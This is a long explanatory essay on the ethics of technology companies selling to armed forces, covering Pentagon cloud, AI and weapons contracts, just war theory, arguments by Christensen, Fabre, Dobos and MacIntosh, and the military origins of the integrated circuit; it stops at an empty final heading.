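# Whether technology companies should sell to military customers

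## What technology firms sell to armed forces, and what is in dispute

Technology companies sell armed forces everything from email accounts to armed drones, and people inside and outside those companies disagree about whether they should. A military customer is an armed force, a defence ministry or a military intelligence agency that buys a firm's products, directly or through a contractor. The largest is the US Department of Defense, or Pentagon, which the US government has also called the Department of War since September 2025.

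Opinion in the American technology industry has changed quickly. *‘Better put some chips down or you’re going to miss out’* (Gordon, 2025) reports that working with the military used to be taboo in the industry and that staff at companies such as Google protested against it. In September 2025 a senior vice president of Anduril, a defence start-up, told a business conference that her firm had been the most controversial company in tech six years earlier but now met with enthusiasm. Speakers at the conference attributed the change to the war in Ukraine and rivalry with China. Objections have continued, and they concern a much wider range of products than drones.

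### From office software to weapons

Much of what armed forces buy is ordinary technology, such as office software, most of which is general-purpose (sold in the same form to civilian and military buyers) or close to it. Pentagon staff write documents and email in Microsoft 365, which companies all over the world also rent. The Pentagon uses so much Oracle software that in July 2026 it signed a contract worth up to $6.99 billion to consolidate the licences (Stanciuc, 2026, *Oracle wins Pentagon software deal worth up to $7bn*). Staff can also use AI chatbots through an internal portal, which added ChatGPT and Grok alongside Google's Gemini in August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

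Technology firms sell armed forces several dual-use products, meaning products with both civilian and military applications. One is cloud computing, the rental of storage and processing power in a supplier's data centres. In June 2026 the US Navy placed cloud orders with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle (Smith, 2026, *Navy's Neptune Awards Four JWCC Cloud Task Orders*). Another is satellite imagery. Planet, Maxar and BlackSky have sold images of the Earth to civilian buyers, and in 2022 all three signed long contracts with the National Reconnaissance Office, the Pentagon agency that runs American spy satellites. Firms also sell logistics software, such as the C3 AI product that the US Air Force uses to forecast which aircraft parts are about to fail.

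Other products are used closer to the fighting. Palantir's software combines records from separate databases so that intelligence analysts and others can search them together. Software is also used to identify targets, as in Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to pick out objects in drone footage. The products closest to the fighting are weapons. Allen Control Systems, a start-up, designs a robotic gun that shoots down drones, and Anduril makes drones, interceptors and the software that coordinates them.

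The kind of product does not determine how it is used, so this list does not run neatly from harmless to harmful. A gun that fires only at drones over a power station may well hurt fewer people than a database does. A cloud account can hold a navy's payroll or a spy agency's telephone intercepts. Privacy International's *What does it mean when Big Tech goes to war?* recounts that Israel's defence ministry used Microsoft's services to process intercepts, and that Microsoft later withdrew part of what it supplied.

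### Who sells, and for how much

The big contracts now go to three groups of firms. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share a Pentagon cloud contract with a ceiling of $9 billion, which the department wants to open to more suppliers (Wakeman, 2026, *Pentagon to solicit entrants for next giant cloud-service contract vehicle*). In September 2026, the Pentagon asked for offers on a new cloud contract worth up to $21.6 billion (Edwards, 2026, *DISA Seeks Offers for $21.6B JWCC UCM Core Cloud IDIQ*).

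AI developers are newer to military sales. OpenAI signed a $200 million military contract in June 2025, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. By mid-July, the Pentagon had also engaged Google, Anthropic and xAI (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). Anthropic has since fallen out with the Pentagon over limits on use. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) describes the transfer of Anthropic's classified work to other suppliers.

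Other firms set out to serve armed forces from the start. According to Mathews (2026), the Pentagon moved beyond pilot projects with a few of these start-ups in March 2026 and began including them in core missions. The two largest awards went to Palantir, whose Army agreement replaced 75 separate contracts (U.S. Army, 2025), and Anduril, whose Army contract replaced more than 120 separate purchases (U.S. Army, 2026). European firms sell to the US too. The German Marshall Fund's *Guidelines for Advancing Transatlantic Defense Tech Collaboration* (2026) counted eight US government contracts among Europe's top five defence start-ups.

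| Supplier | What it sells | Customer and date | Value | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anduril | Hardware, software, data and computing infrastructure | US Army, March 2026 | Up to $20 billion over 10 years | U.S. Army |
| Palantir | Data integration, analysis and AI tools | US Army, July 2025 | Up to $10 billion over as many as 10 years | U.S. Army |
| Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle | Cloud computing | Pentagon, current contract | Up to $9 billion, shared | Wakeman |
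| Oracle | Software licences | Pentagon, July 2026 | Up to $6.99 billion, of which $3.31 billion is a five-year base | Stanciuc |
| OpenAI | AI models | Pentagon, June 2025 | $200 million | Business & Human Rights Resource Centre |

The Army describes both of its figures as the maximum potential value, with no commitment to spend it, but headlines tend to report such ceilings as sales. Even if the Army spent the full amount, Anduril and Palantir would together receive about $3 billion a year, or 0.3% of US military spending in 2025.

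World military spending was $2,887 billion, or 2.5% of the world's economic output, according to the annual fact sheet of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026). It rose 2.9% after inflation, the eleventh yearly rise in a row. The United States spent $954 billion, a third of the total, followed by China with an estimated $336 billion and Russia with $190 billion. The 32 members of NATO together accounted for 55%. American spending fell by 7.5%, mainly because Congress approved no new supplementary money for military aid to Ukraine, while spending in the rest of the world rose by 9.2%. The American fall looks temporary, since the Brennan Center puts the Pentagon's budget for fiscal year 2026 at $1 trillion, up more than 13%.

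Technology firms are taking a growing share of this money. SIPRI's *Global arms industry revenues reach record high* (2026) found that the hundred largest arms producers earned $766 billion from arms and military services in 2025. Anduril and Palantir entered that ranking for the first time and had the fastest growth in it, at 115% and 67% respectively.

### Questions that public debate runs together

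A dispute over a military contract usually involves several questions. One is whether a firm may sell to any armed force. The most familiar reason to say it may not is pacifism, the view that war is always wrong, but few people who object to particular contracts are pacifists.

Critics far more often object to a particular military customer than to all of them. Hardly anyone who would supply Ukraine's army would also supply Russia's. Gordon notes that Google fired several employees in 2024 for protesting the company's work with the Israeli military during its invasion of Gaza. Someone could fully share their objection and still be glad for Google to sell to Finland's.

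Objections to a military sale can depend on the product as well as the customer. An engineer might be content for an army to use her company's email system but appalled if it used the company's image recognition. A firm that says it "supports the troops" has not said which of these products it plans to sell.

A contract may contain a usage restriction, which forbids the buyer certain uses, or it may grant all lawful uses, which lets the buyer do anything the law permits. Outsiders can seldom tell which terms a contract contains. The news site The Intercept had to sue to obtain records of the Pentagon's dealings with the AI developers, according to *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026). Privacy International expects firms to struggle to get safeguards into their contracts with governments, and argues that if they cannot, perhaps they should not work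 with governments at all.

Finally, a firm might have a duty to sell. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, has said that "the West has empirically lost deterrence" against China, a remark that the Brennan Center quotes critically. If he is right, firms have a reason to help, but not necessarily a duty. A passer-by who can pull a child from a shallow pond must do so, but most people would not demand the same of someone who cannot swim. A firm's duty to supply would depend on how grave the need is, whether the firm can meet it, and how much it would have to sacrifice. Defenders of military sales often write as though rebutting an argument against selling establishes a duty to sell, when it shows only that the firm may sell.

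The law alone does not settle these questions. Governments license many exports that later do harm. Human Rights Watch (2026) reported that European Union states kept exporting surveillance technology to countries where it had likely contributed to abuses, despite EU rules written to prevent this. Loopholes are only part of the explanation. The philosopher Seth Lazar gives a deeper reason why the law of war and its morality may differ. Lawmakers know that people will break rules and that soldiers often lack vital information, such as whether their side's cause is just. They may therefore choose rules that work tolerably well among ignorant and fallible people, and such rules can permit acts that are wrong. For a supplier, the legality of a customer's use is therefore relevant evidence but does not settle the moral question.

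The right answer can also depend on who is deciding. A firm chooses its customers. An employee chooses whether to work on a contract, object or leave, and may have reasons of conscience that the firm does not share. A pacifist engineer could rightly refuse to build something that her employer may rightly sell. An investor chooses what to fund, often indirectly. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre asks whether pension savers are paying for military AI without knowing it. People also give reasons that are not moral, such as financial returns. A founder of Allen Control Systems told the 2025 conference that with conflict rising, a venture investor had better "put some chips down" or miss out.

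### Ideas from the ethics of war

Whether it is wrong to supply an army depends partly on whether the army's actions are wrong. Just war theory is the main body of thought on that subject. It falls between pacifism and realism, the view that moral judgement does not apply to war, and it distinguishes the morality of going to war from the morality of how the war is fought.

A state needs a just cause to go to war. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *War*, the just war tradition recognises only two: defending one's own state or an ally against attack, and stopping atrocities on the scale of genocide. The list is short because war does so much harm. The war that followed the 2003 invasion of Iraq directly or indirectly caused half a million deaths in eight years.

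A war with a just cause must also be proportionate, which means the good it achieves has to outweigh the harm it does. It must also be necessary. If someone is trying to kill you, killing her is proportionate, but if you could stop her by knocking her out, killing her is unnecessary and so wrong. Proportionality compares an act with doing nothing to stop the threat, while necessity compares it with the other ways of stopping it. People have to make both judgements before they know the results, so they must rely on the harms and benefits they can reasonably expect. A supplier also has to judge in advance, usually even earlier, since it may sign a ten-year contract without knowing what wars will be fought in that time.

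The central rule of conduct in war is to protect civilians, which philosophers call discrimination. Soldiers may aim only at military targets. They may cause civilian harm that they foresee but do not intend, provided it is proportionate to the military advantage and they have no less harmful way to gain that advantage.

Philosophers disagree about whether the justice of a war's cause affects what soldiers may do in it. Traditionalists, of whom Michael Walzer is the most influential, hold that soldiers who follow the rules of conduct in war act permissibly whichever side they are on. Revisionists reply that soldiers fighting for an unjust cause cannot make their killing right by following the rules. The disagreement matters to companies that sell to armed forces. If an aggressor's army uses a targeting system that hits only enemy soldiers, traditionalists would say the soldiers operating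 it do no wrong, while revisionists would say every one of those deaths is a wrong, however accurate the system is.

The distinction between intending a harm and merely foreseeing it comes from the doctrine of double effect, usually credited to Thomas Aquinas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* illustrates it with two bombers. One kills civilians to break the enemy's will. The other bombs a military target, knowing the explosion will kill the same number of civilians nearby. Many people judge that the first acts wrongly but the second might not, because only the first uses the deaths as a means to his end.

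This doctrine is easy to abuse. It allows people to cause harm they foresee but do not intend only if the good at stake is serious enough to justify the harm and they try to keep the harm small. In Walzer's view, that includes accepting some extra risk or giving up some of the benefit. A doctor who treated the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine could not excuse himself by saying that he foresaw the death but did not intend it. Similarly, a cloud company that never wanted anyone bombed would still have to show that what it helped to achieve was worth the harm it could foresee, and that it had done what it could to reduce that harm.

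The philosopher Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to say that someone caused a result intentionally when they disapprove of the result. Critics and defenders of the same contract may therefore disagree about what the supplier meant to do because they already disagree about whether it was wrong.

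## The argument from security

The most common argument for selling to armed forces is that people have a right to be safe and armies need equipment to keep them safe. The philosopher James Christensen sets out this argument step by step in *Weapons, Security, & Oppression* (2015). He writes about weapons, the hardest products to defend. If a firm may sell an army rifles, it may presumably also sell that army products that are easier to defend, such as word processors.

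### From a right to security to a permission to sell

Christensen starts from the right not to be assaulted, tortured, raped or killed, which almost nobody denies. Because people have this right, states have a duty to protect their citizens. They cannot do so without weapons to deter and repel armed criminals, terrorists and hostile governments. Many states cannot make enough good weapons themselves and must buy them abroad. Others could make their own but would do better to buy them and employ their workers elsewhere. No state can buy weapons unless somebody may sell them, so some sales must be permissible.

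A critic might deny that states need weapons, since states could in principle make everyone safer by abolishing weapons worldwide. Christensen replies that no state can bring this about. Even if all states agreed to disarm, some might hide some weapons or rearm later. A state could instead rely on an ally's army, but the ally might one day be unable or unwilling to help.

The final step is weaker than the others when applied to private firms, because a state can buy weapons as long as one supplier exists, and that supplier could be a state-owned factory. Christensen answers that competition between suppliers has advantages, which creates a presumption in favour of letting firms take part. That is a modest reason, and a serious reason against a particular sale would outweigh it.

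Some people object that arms makers profit from injustice, because they would have few customers if nobody attacked anyone. Christensen points out that the same is true of locksmiths and insurers, and nobody wants to abolish locks. The comparison answers the complaint about profit, but drones differ from locks because an army can use a drone it bought for defence to attack its neighbours.

### Limits that come from the same right

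If companies may sell to militaries because this protects people's security, that reason cannot justify sales that destroy it. Christensen therefore rules out weapons that kill indiscriminately, such as nerve gas, which drifts far beyond the battlefield, and landmines, which go on maiming people long after a war. He argues that if nobody may use something, nobody may profit from enabling others to use it. He makes a possible exception for nuclear weapons, because threatening to use them might be permissible if the threat makes their use less likely. It would likewise be wrong to sell any army targeting software that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, even if the army had a just cause.

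Christensen also rules out sales to what he calls outlaw states, which oppress their own people or attack others unjustly. He thinks anyone who arms such a state becomes partly responsible for its crimes. He writes mainly about what governments may sell or license, but believes the same reasons apply to firms.

One of his examples is Uzbekistan, which received large quantities of American weapons after the attacks of September 2001. In 2006 the US State Department described torture there as systematic. The weapons gave the security forces tools for violence and strengthened the government against dissidents and against foreign powers that might intervene. The sales also showed that other countries would cooperate with the government however it behaved. Most of these effects do not require a weapon. A searchable database of dissidents would also strengthen a government against them, and a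 cloud contract shows the same willingness to cooperate.

Governments often argue that such sales protect their own citizens, as the United States did when it armed repressive allies against terrorism. Christensen doubts that this made Americans safer, since arming a hated regime may bring recruits to the terrorists who oppose it. He also denies that people have a right to the greatest possible security. A wealthy mother could make her child slightly safer by hiring a guard to patrol the house, but she has no duty to do so if the neighbourhood is safe, the doors are locked and the alarm is on. Her child already has adequate security, which is what the child has a right to.

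Even a threat to adequate security would not justify every means of meeting it. Someone late for a friend's wedding may not run red lights. If he had a dying passenger, he could drive faster, but still not with complete disregard for other people's lives. A mother whose child needs a new heart may not kill a stranger for his heart, even though the harm she would prevent is as great as the harm she would do. Similarly, Christensen argues, a state must protect its citizens by permissible means, which do not include arming torturers.

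Christensen (2019), in *Arming the Outlaws*, considers an exception for outlaw states that are themselves victims of aggression, since a state that fights back may protect its citizens as well as its rulers. His summary in The Conversation, *Can selling weapons to oppressive and violent states ever be justified?*, gives the example of American arms for the Soviet Union in the Second World War, which helped the Red Army resist the even worse oppression of the Nazis. Such a transfer must still do better than other ways of helping. Christensen thinks few would meet this standard, because the regime can later turn the weapons on its own people, pass them on or lose them to looters. He also rejects the excuse that another supplier would step in, partly because competition lowers the price a tyrant pays.

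### Whether firms should sell

Christensen's argument shows that some firms may sell to some armies. Several technology executives go further and think those firms should. In *The Technological Republic* (2025), Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, and Nicholas Zamiska, its head of corporate affairs, write that Silicon Valley's engineers have "an affirmative obligation to participate in the defense of the nation". Palantir posted a 22-point summary of the book in April 2026, which drew 32 million views within days, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures ‘harmful’ and ‘middling’*.

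Cécile Fabre argues for a duty of roughly this kind in *War, Duties to Protect, and Military Abolitionism*. She argues that people who fight a just war are often protecting others from grave harm, which people sometimes have a duty to do, and that this can require preparation. A passer-by who cannot save a drowning child because she cannot swim may still have been wrong not to learn, if learning was easy and she had good reason to expect that she would one day face this situation. Fabre calls the duty to prepare a prospective duty. She argues that citizens who can foresee needing an army should likewise build one in advance, unless doing so would place an excessive burden on them or others.

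The duty Fabre describes belongs to citizens as a group, and they can meet most of it by paying taxes. It applies to a particular firm only if the army lacks something it needs to provide adequate security and the firm is one of the few that can supply it without too great a burden. Such a firm is like the only swimmer near a drowning person. A company that sells one of several similar office suites is in a different position, because the army can buy from a competitor.

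A duty based on need would also be less profitable than its advocates may expect. Christensen suggests that if a legitimate state cannot afford the weapons it needs against an unjust attack, other countries may have to give them free of charge. A firm with a duty of rescue could ask someone to cover its costs but could not refuse to supply the state under attack because another customer offered more.

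Karp and Zamiska argue mainly that the technology industry owes a debt to the state. They recall that the US government funded much of the research behind modern computing and that Silicon Valley used to make weapons. Fairchild, the parent of a pioneering chip maker, built reconnaissance equipment for spy satellites, and for a time after the Second World War all the US Navy's ballistic missiles came from Santa Clara County. They conclude that the industry must "support the state that made its rise possible". They also complain that today's engineers enjoy the protection of the American "security umbrella" without bearing any of its costs.

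However, owing a debt for past help does not determine how to repay it. Technology workers pay taxes, part of which funds the army. Karp and Zamiska themselves list medicine and education among the national needs that Silicon Valley has neglected, so a firm that developed a cancer drug would presumably be repaying the country too. Their complaint about the security umbrella is more convincing if the burden they have in mind is danger. Palantir's 22-point summary, *The Technological Republic, in brief*, accordingly proposes universal national service. But the army pays a company for its software, and the company takes on none of a soldier's danger. The Libertarian Institute objects on similar grounds to treating weapons work as military service.

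If people owed military help to whichever state had educated and protected them, Russian engineers would have to build missiles for Russia. Karp and Zamiska would hardly accept that. They also need the premise that the United States and its allies deserve help because of what they protect, which they supply by crediting the West with the modern protection of individual rights. Their case therefore depends more on whether the customer is just than on what engineers owe their state.

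Another argument appeals to deterrence. Palantir's summary predicts "a new era of deterrence built on A.I." and warns that America's adversaries "will not pause to indulge in theatrical debates" about military technology. Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded Palantir and now invests in defence start-ups, similarly argues in *Our Duties as Defense Technologists* that technological superiority is essential to American defence, "which obligates technologists to participate". He adds that without people willing to do this work, Americans would be speaking German, Russian or Chinese.

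The historical evidence for deterrence is hard to interpret because nobody can observe how the Cold War would have gone without American weapons. Palantir's summary credits American power with nearly a century without war between great powers. Edmund Byrne, in *Can Arms Be Sold Responsibly in the Global Market?*, counts 125 wars in less developed countries between 1945 and 1991, with 40 million deaths. Both could be right, since American weapons may have prevented a third world war while doing nothing to prevent smaller wars, or even contributing to them.

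Even if deterrence works, it is unclear how large a technical lead it requires. Karp and Zamiska want the United States and its allies to stay "as dominant in this century as they were in the last". But the mother in Christensen's example has no duty to hire a guard, and citizens likewise have no obvious right to dominance. The best reply is that security in war is relative. A navy that was adequate last year may be useless once a rival can sink it with cheap drones, and a country that aims only to keep level may notice too late that it has fallen behind. This reply supports keeping up, with some margin for error, but not seeking every advantage, especially since a rival that sees the margin grow will feel less safe and try to close it.

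A society can also need a kind of work without any particular person having a duty to do it, as with surgery. Lonsdale's argument was stronger in 2018, when, as he recalls, employees at big technology companies scorned defence work and most venture capital firms scoffed at it. He now describes "an army of young engineers" eager to join. If they are as capable as he suggests, an engineer who would rather do something else now has less of a duty to join them.

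Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, defended military work in 2018 after some employees objected to it. In Microsoft's *Technology and the US military* (2018), he wrote that the company wanted the people who defend the country to have "access to the nation's best technology". Axios' *Microsoft defends work with U.S. military* (2018) quotes him as saying that these people "need and deserve our support", and VentureBeat's *Microsoft to U.S. military* reports his argument that everyone in the country depends on its defence. Palantir makes the same appeal: "If a U.S. Marine asks for a better rifle, we should build it". On this view, citizens can keep debating the war while equipping the people they have sent to fight it.

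This appeal is strongest for equipment that keeps soldiers alive. Someone who thinks a war is unjust can consistently want the soldiers in it to have good body armour and field hospitals. A better rifle may protect them too, but it also helps them kill people who, if the war is unjust, may have done nothing to deserve it. The duty to equip soldiers falls first on the government that sent them, and a firm that opposed the war has not made the same commitment.

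Most of these advocates sell to armed forces or invest in firms that do. Lonsdale acknowledges that anyone with a large financial interest in defence has at least a slight incentive to favour confrontation, and writes that he has seen this happen many times. Byrne is harsher, and claims that arms purchases mainly serve companies' need for revenue rather than citizens' need for protection. Advocates with a financial interest can still be right, but their estimates of how much weaponry a country needs deserve an independent check.

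### Whether armies are worth having

The argument from security assumes that armies protect people on balance. Pacifists could use Christensen's own example to object that if a mother may not kill a stranger to save her child, an army may not kill civilians to save its citizens. A just war theorist would answer with the doctrine of double effect. The mother needs the stranger's heart, whereas the army gains nothing from the civilians' deaths and must try to avoid them. Someone who finds that distinction too weak to justify so many deaths will remain a pacifist. But refusing to fight also lets people die. Fabre thinks that unarmed peacekeepers can shield some victims, but that expecting them to cope alone with conflicts like those in Syria or Yemen is too optimistic.

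Ned Dobos, a philosopher who teaches at the Australian Defence Force Academy, accepts that war can be justified but doubts that armies are. In *Ethics, Security, and the War-Machine* (2020) he applies the test of proportionality to keeping an army in peacetime as well as to going to war. According to Fabre's summary, he lists five harms besides the expense:

- Training wears away soldiers' natural horror of killing.
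- Armies sometimes overthrow the governments they serve.
- An army may provoke an attack by frightening its neighbours.
- Governments with armies are likely to use them in unjust wars.
- Military values spread into civilian life.

Dobos also thinks countries have alternatives. In *Ethics, Security, and the War Machine* (2020), an article from his university, UNSW, he says that strikes, boycotts and mass non-cooperation can be much more effective than violence at removing unwanted rulers, including foreign ones. This is plausible for rulers who need the population to work for them, but less so for an invader who wants the land and would be content for the people to leave.

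Readers disagree about how far Dobos's case goes. Matthew Malcolm, who reviewed the book as a full-time member of the military, thinks Dobos has shown that the value of a permanent army is an open question. David Swanson (2022), a campaigner against war, thinks the book makes the case for abolition even though Dobos does not say so.

Fabre calls Dobos's case against standing armies the best yet, and answers four of its five points. She accepts that training can injure soldiers morally, but thinks that adults may consent to the risk if the army helps them recover. Dobos notes that no army runs such a programme. Fabre argues that the danger of a coup should count heavily in Mali or Thailand, but much less in France or Spain, where civilian leaders have faced down their soldiers. She also suspects that few countries are likely to be attacked merely because they have an army.

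Fabre has the most trouble answering Dobos's argument about unjust wars. He argues that even well-meaning leaders overestimate their chances of victory and their ability to limit casualties, and that they blame enemy civilians too readily. He infers that people should presume any war they are tempted to fight is unjust in some way. Fabre agrees. She says we ought to abolish armies if the risk of wrongly killing people were equal to the risk of failing to protect others, because killing is worse than letting die. But she thinks the risks are often unequal, since an army might save many more people than it wrongly kills. That depends on the army and its government. Fabre leaves aside the spread of military values because Dobos's discussion of it is largely about the United States, but most of the firms in this dispute and their largest military customer are American.

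Refusing one contract will not disband an army, so a firm need not decide whether Dobos is right about armies in general, but it does need to consider how well its own customer protects people and what the drawbacks are. Fabre stresses that her argument allows Western democracies to shrink their armed forces. The right to security justifies equipping an army large enough to protect people adequately, and the customer's army may be larger than that.

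### Selling before anyone knows the war

Armies have to buy most of their equipment before they need it, so a company equips an army without knowing which wars it will fight or who will command it. Smith made an especially broad promise at a defence forum, saying that Microsoft would give the US military "all the technology we create. Full stop." MSPoweruser's *Despite employee objections, Microsoft confirm they will provide the US Military* called this unconditional support.

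Lonsdale helped found Palantir in 2003 to support American intelligence work against terrorists. He remains proud of the company and credits it with helping to prevent dozens of attacks. Yet he writes that the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq went on longer than anyone had imagined, cost about $8 trillion and left the public confused about what the wars had achieved. He thinks voters and their representatives should decide on war and peace, but a company still chooses whether to supply the government that voters elect.

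In 2011 the US government approved a $30 billion sale of F-15 aircraft to Saudi Arabia, hoping to stabilise the Middle East. Four years later, Saudi Arabia began bombing Yemen. Christensen, in *The Morality of Substitution Intervention*, describes that campaign as indiscriminate and notes that Western states supplied weapons for it.

Christensen's earlier discussion of rebel groups explains why such sales are risky. A country that sends its own jets to help rebels can call them home if the rebels start killing civilians, but it cannot take back rifles it has given them. He calls weapons "a gift that keeps on giving" and imagines a future in which suppliers could disable them remotely. Cloud services already come close to this, as Microsoft showed when it withdrew some of the services it supplied to Israel's defence ministry. A program that an army runs on its own isolated computers is much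 harder to recall, and a contract may forbid the supplier to switch anything off.

Uncertainty about the future cannot rule out every sale. If suppliers waited for a just war to begin, the defenders might lose it before the equipment arrived. A supplier has to judge the institution instead. Rob Arnett, a US Air Force officer, suggests how in The Strategy Bridge's *Ethics and Arms Sales* (2016). He adapts six tests from just war theory:

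- The buyer's government has its people's support and looks after them.
- It has a legitimate reason to want the weapons, and a history of using force only for such reasons.
- It is likely to use force to establish a stable peace.
- It has a reasonable chance of success.
- It could not achieve its aims without force.
- It is likely to use force proportionately.

Arnett tells government officials to assume that the buyer will eventually use the weapons and that the seller will have no say in how. He would let governments relax the tests for political reasons, as with the Saudi aircraft. A firm could apply the same tests, though usually with less information about the buyer than its government has.

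### Selling to whoever can pay

Christensen and Arnett both want sellers to care who the buyer is, but Duncan MacIntosh argues in *The Sniper and the Psychopath* that the world sometimes needs sellers who don't. In his parable, a sniper has wounded one member of a platoon and kills each comrade who runs out to rescue him. The others could retreat safely, but friendship, duty and promises hold them there. One of them is a psychopath who cares only about himself. He shoots the wounded man, and the rest, outraged but secretly grateful, escape with him. MacIntosh thinks the arms industry can play a similar part by supplying what societies sometimes need and sparing everyone else the guilt. The psychopath in his comparison stands for the profit motive, and he says that many of the people he has met in the industry are unusually conscientious.

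MacIntosh then imagines two small nations fighting an endless war, with neither clearly in the right. If a seller supplies whichever can afford the best weapons, that side wins and the killing stops. He adds that the richer side is usually the better one, because rights, the rule of law and freedom from corruption attract people and make economies grow.

Selling to the highest bidder ends the war only if the other side cannot buy too. A seller who cares only about money would supply both sides, and the war might last longer. Wealth is also a poor guide to justice between countries of different sizes, since Russia could outbid Ukraine for almost anything. MacIntosh considers a bad regime that grows rich on natural resources and replies that such regimes eventually lose their allies and fall to richer coalitions. He admits he is not sure how to define "eventually", and the regime's fall would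 come too late for the people it had already killed. As an alternative, he is willing to grant that firms should sell only to virtuous buyers, except where neither side has the better claim, which would concede most of what Christensen wants.

The parable is also a poor match for the trade. The wounded soldier had no chance of surviving, whereas most people who die in wars would otherwise have lived. The parable also cannot help a founder who wonders whether a sale is right, because the psychopath is useful only as long as he does not ask that question. MacIntosh accepts that his theory tells nobody to behave like a psychopath. He is more persuasive when he says that people judge the two sides in a war through their own religious, tribal and financial prejudices. A seller that is certain its customer is the good side should consider whether it is doing the same.

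### One product and three customers

Suppose a firm makes software that lets one soldier direct twenty drones. The software finds vehicles in the drones' video and proposes which ones to strike. Three governments ask to buy it.

One buyer leads a small democracy that a neighbour has just invaded. All of Christensen's premises hold, and the firm knows which war its product will serve. The buyer might fail Arnett's test of a reasonable chance of success, but the software could improve that chance, so selling is permissible. If this is the only product that works despite the invader's jamming, the firm is close to being the only one able to help, and it should sell at a price that the government or its allies can pay. It must still make sure that the software can distinguish an army lorry from a bus full of refugees, and plan for the possibility that the invader captures a copy.

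Another request comes from an outlaw state that wants software to guard its border. Software that tracks lorries can also track protesters, so the firm should refuse. If a more brutal neighbour had attacked the state, Christensen's exception might apply, but the firm would first have to ask whether something less dangerous would do, such as a system that only shoots down incoming drones. A just cause would not be enough to justify the sale. In 2014 the United States refused to sell Nigeria 21 attack helicopters for its fight against Boko Haram, an insurgent group that was murdering civilians. Nigeria could not have maintained the helicopters, and its own security forces were killing and torturing people.

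The hardest customer to judge is a great power that protects several small democracies but has also started unjust wars. Christensen's definition, taken literally, would make any country, even a democracy, an outlaw state while it was fighting such a war. A firm therefore has to estimate what this country will do with the software during the contract. The case for selling is stronger if a rival has better drones or if the legislature can stop a reckless commander. If the country is already secure, the firm may be permitted to sell but has no duty to. It could also offer a one-year licence and reconsider each time the government changes or a war begins. A ten-year contract with the United States spans at least two presidential elections, so a firm that signs one without a right to withdraw must keep supplying the military whoever wins.

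## Whether a good mission can justify a military customer

Executives often defend a military contract by appealing to their firm's mission. They may argue that defence is itself that mission, that military revenue can pay for a separate civilian mission, such as spotting wildfires, or that supplying an army could give the firm influence over how the army uses a technology.

### When defence is the mission

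Anduril is the best-known recent example of a firm with a defence mission. Its co-founder Trae Stephens worked for a US intelligence agency and then for Palantir before joining Founders Fund, a venture capital firm. According to Fortune (2026), he spent three years looking for a defence technology company worth backing, found none, and started Anduril in 2017. The company took in more than $2 billion in 2025.

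A mission of this kind adds nothing to the argument from security. If a democracy under attack needs interceptors, a firm may sell them whether its founders are motivated by patriotism or money. A firm may not arm an outlaw state, however sincere its founders are. If citizens have a duty to help defend their country, they have it whatever their employer's mission is.

Stephens also thinks that firms not fully committed to defence should stay out of it. He has a point, because an army that relies on a product needs the supplier to keep maintaining it through a long war, and a half-hearted supplier may leave when its staff protest or its civilian customers complain. But an army that applied this rule to its suppliers would have to give up most of its office software. A firm whose only customer is the military would also find it hard to refuse that customer anything. And the advice would remove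 many of Anduril's competitors, which is a reason to check it, though it doesn't make the advice wrong.

### Military revenue for a civilian mission

A firm with a civilian mission needs a longer argument, with five premises:

- The mission is good.
- The sale advances it, because the firm would achieve less without the money.
- No less troubling customer would provide the money.
- The harm that the sale contributes to is proportionate to the good.
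- The mission survives the customer, so that the firm still pursues it once an army pays many of the bills.

A mission can justify a sale only if the mission is specific enough for the company to notice when it has stopped pursuing it. The satellite company Planet has a legal purpose of moving humanity towards "a more sustainable, secure, and prosperous world". This could cover detecting wildfires, which few people would dispute is good, but it could also cover spying, since a spy satellite might make the world more secure.

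### Armies as early customers

The best-known evidence that military sales can advance a civilian technology comes from the integrated circuit, or chip, which engineers at Texas Instruments and Fairchild invented in the late 1950s. Early chips were slow and cost many times as much as the transistors they replaced. The Computer History Museum's *1962* explains that makers of missiles and spacecraft were among the few customers who would pay, because they badly needed small parts that used little power.

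According to History of Computer Communications' *The Integrated Circuit*, the US government bought every chip the industry shipped in 1962, for $4 million. Its share fell to 72% of a $79 million market in 1965 and 37% of a $312 million market in 1968. Government spending rose throughout, reaching $115 million in 1968, while other customers' annual purchases grew from nothing to $197 million. The same history credits the government's bulk orders with lowering the cost of chips and dispelling doubts about their reliability.

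Robert Noyce, who invented one version of the chip and ran Fairchild's semiconductor division, thought military money stimulated research. In *Integrated circuits in military equipment*, he wrote that an initial $2 million from the government had led to about $100 million of research and development, much of it paid for by companies. He was selling to the military at the time, and he could not know how much of that research companies would have done anyway.

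This history supports the claim that a sale can advance a mission, but it gives less support to the claim that only an army would pay. Many early government orders came from NASA, a civilian agency. FedTech (2018) reports that by the mid-1960s NASA was buying 60% of the chips made in the United States, and that Fairchild shipped about 100,000 for the Apollo moon programme in 1964 alone. According to EEJournal, the MIT laboratory that designed Apollo's computer paid Fairchild $43.50 per chip in February 1962 and $29.10 two months later. The Computer History Museum notes that the Minuteman II nuclear missile had become the largest single consumer of chips by 1965, but a chip maker that objected to nuclear missiles could have sold to NASA in the years when it most needed a customer.

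Nobody can know how the chip industry would have developed in the 1960s without the Minuteman missile. Apollo's demand for chips might have been enough, or cheap chips might have arrived a few years later. The cases people remember are also a biased sample, because technologies that an army paid for and civilians never adopted don't become famous examples.

GPS, another favourite example, is weak evidence on whether a private firm should fund a civilian mission by selling to an army, because it was a government project. The US military built it for its own use, and civilians now use it free of charge. A military owner can also limit civilian use. Until 2000, the Pentagon deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate, so a receiver could be wrong by about 100 metres.

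### Whether the mission survives

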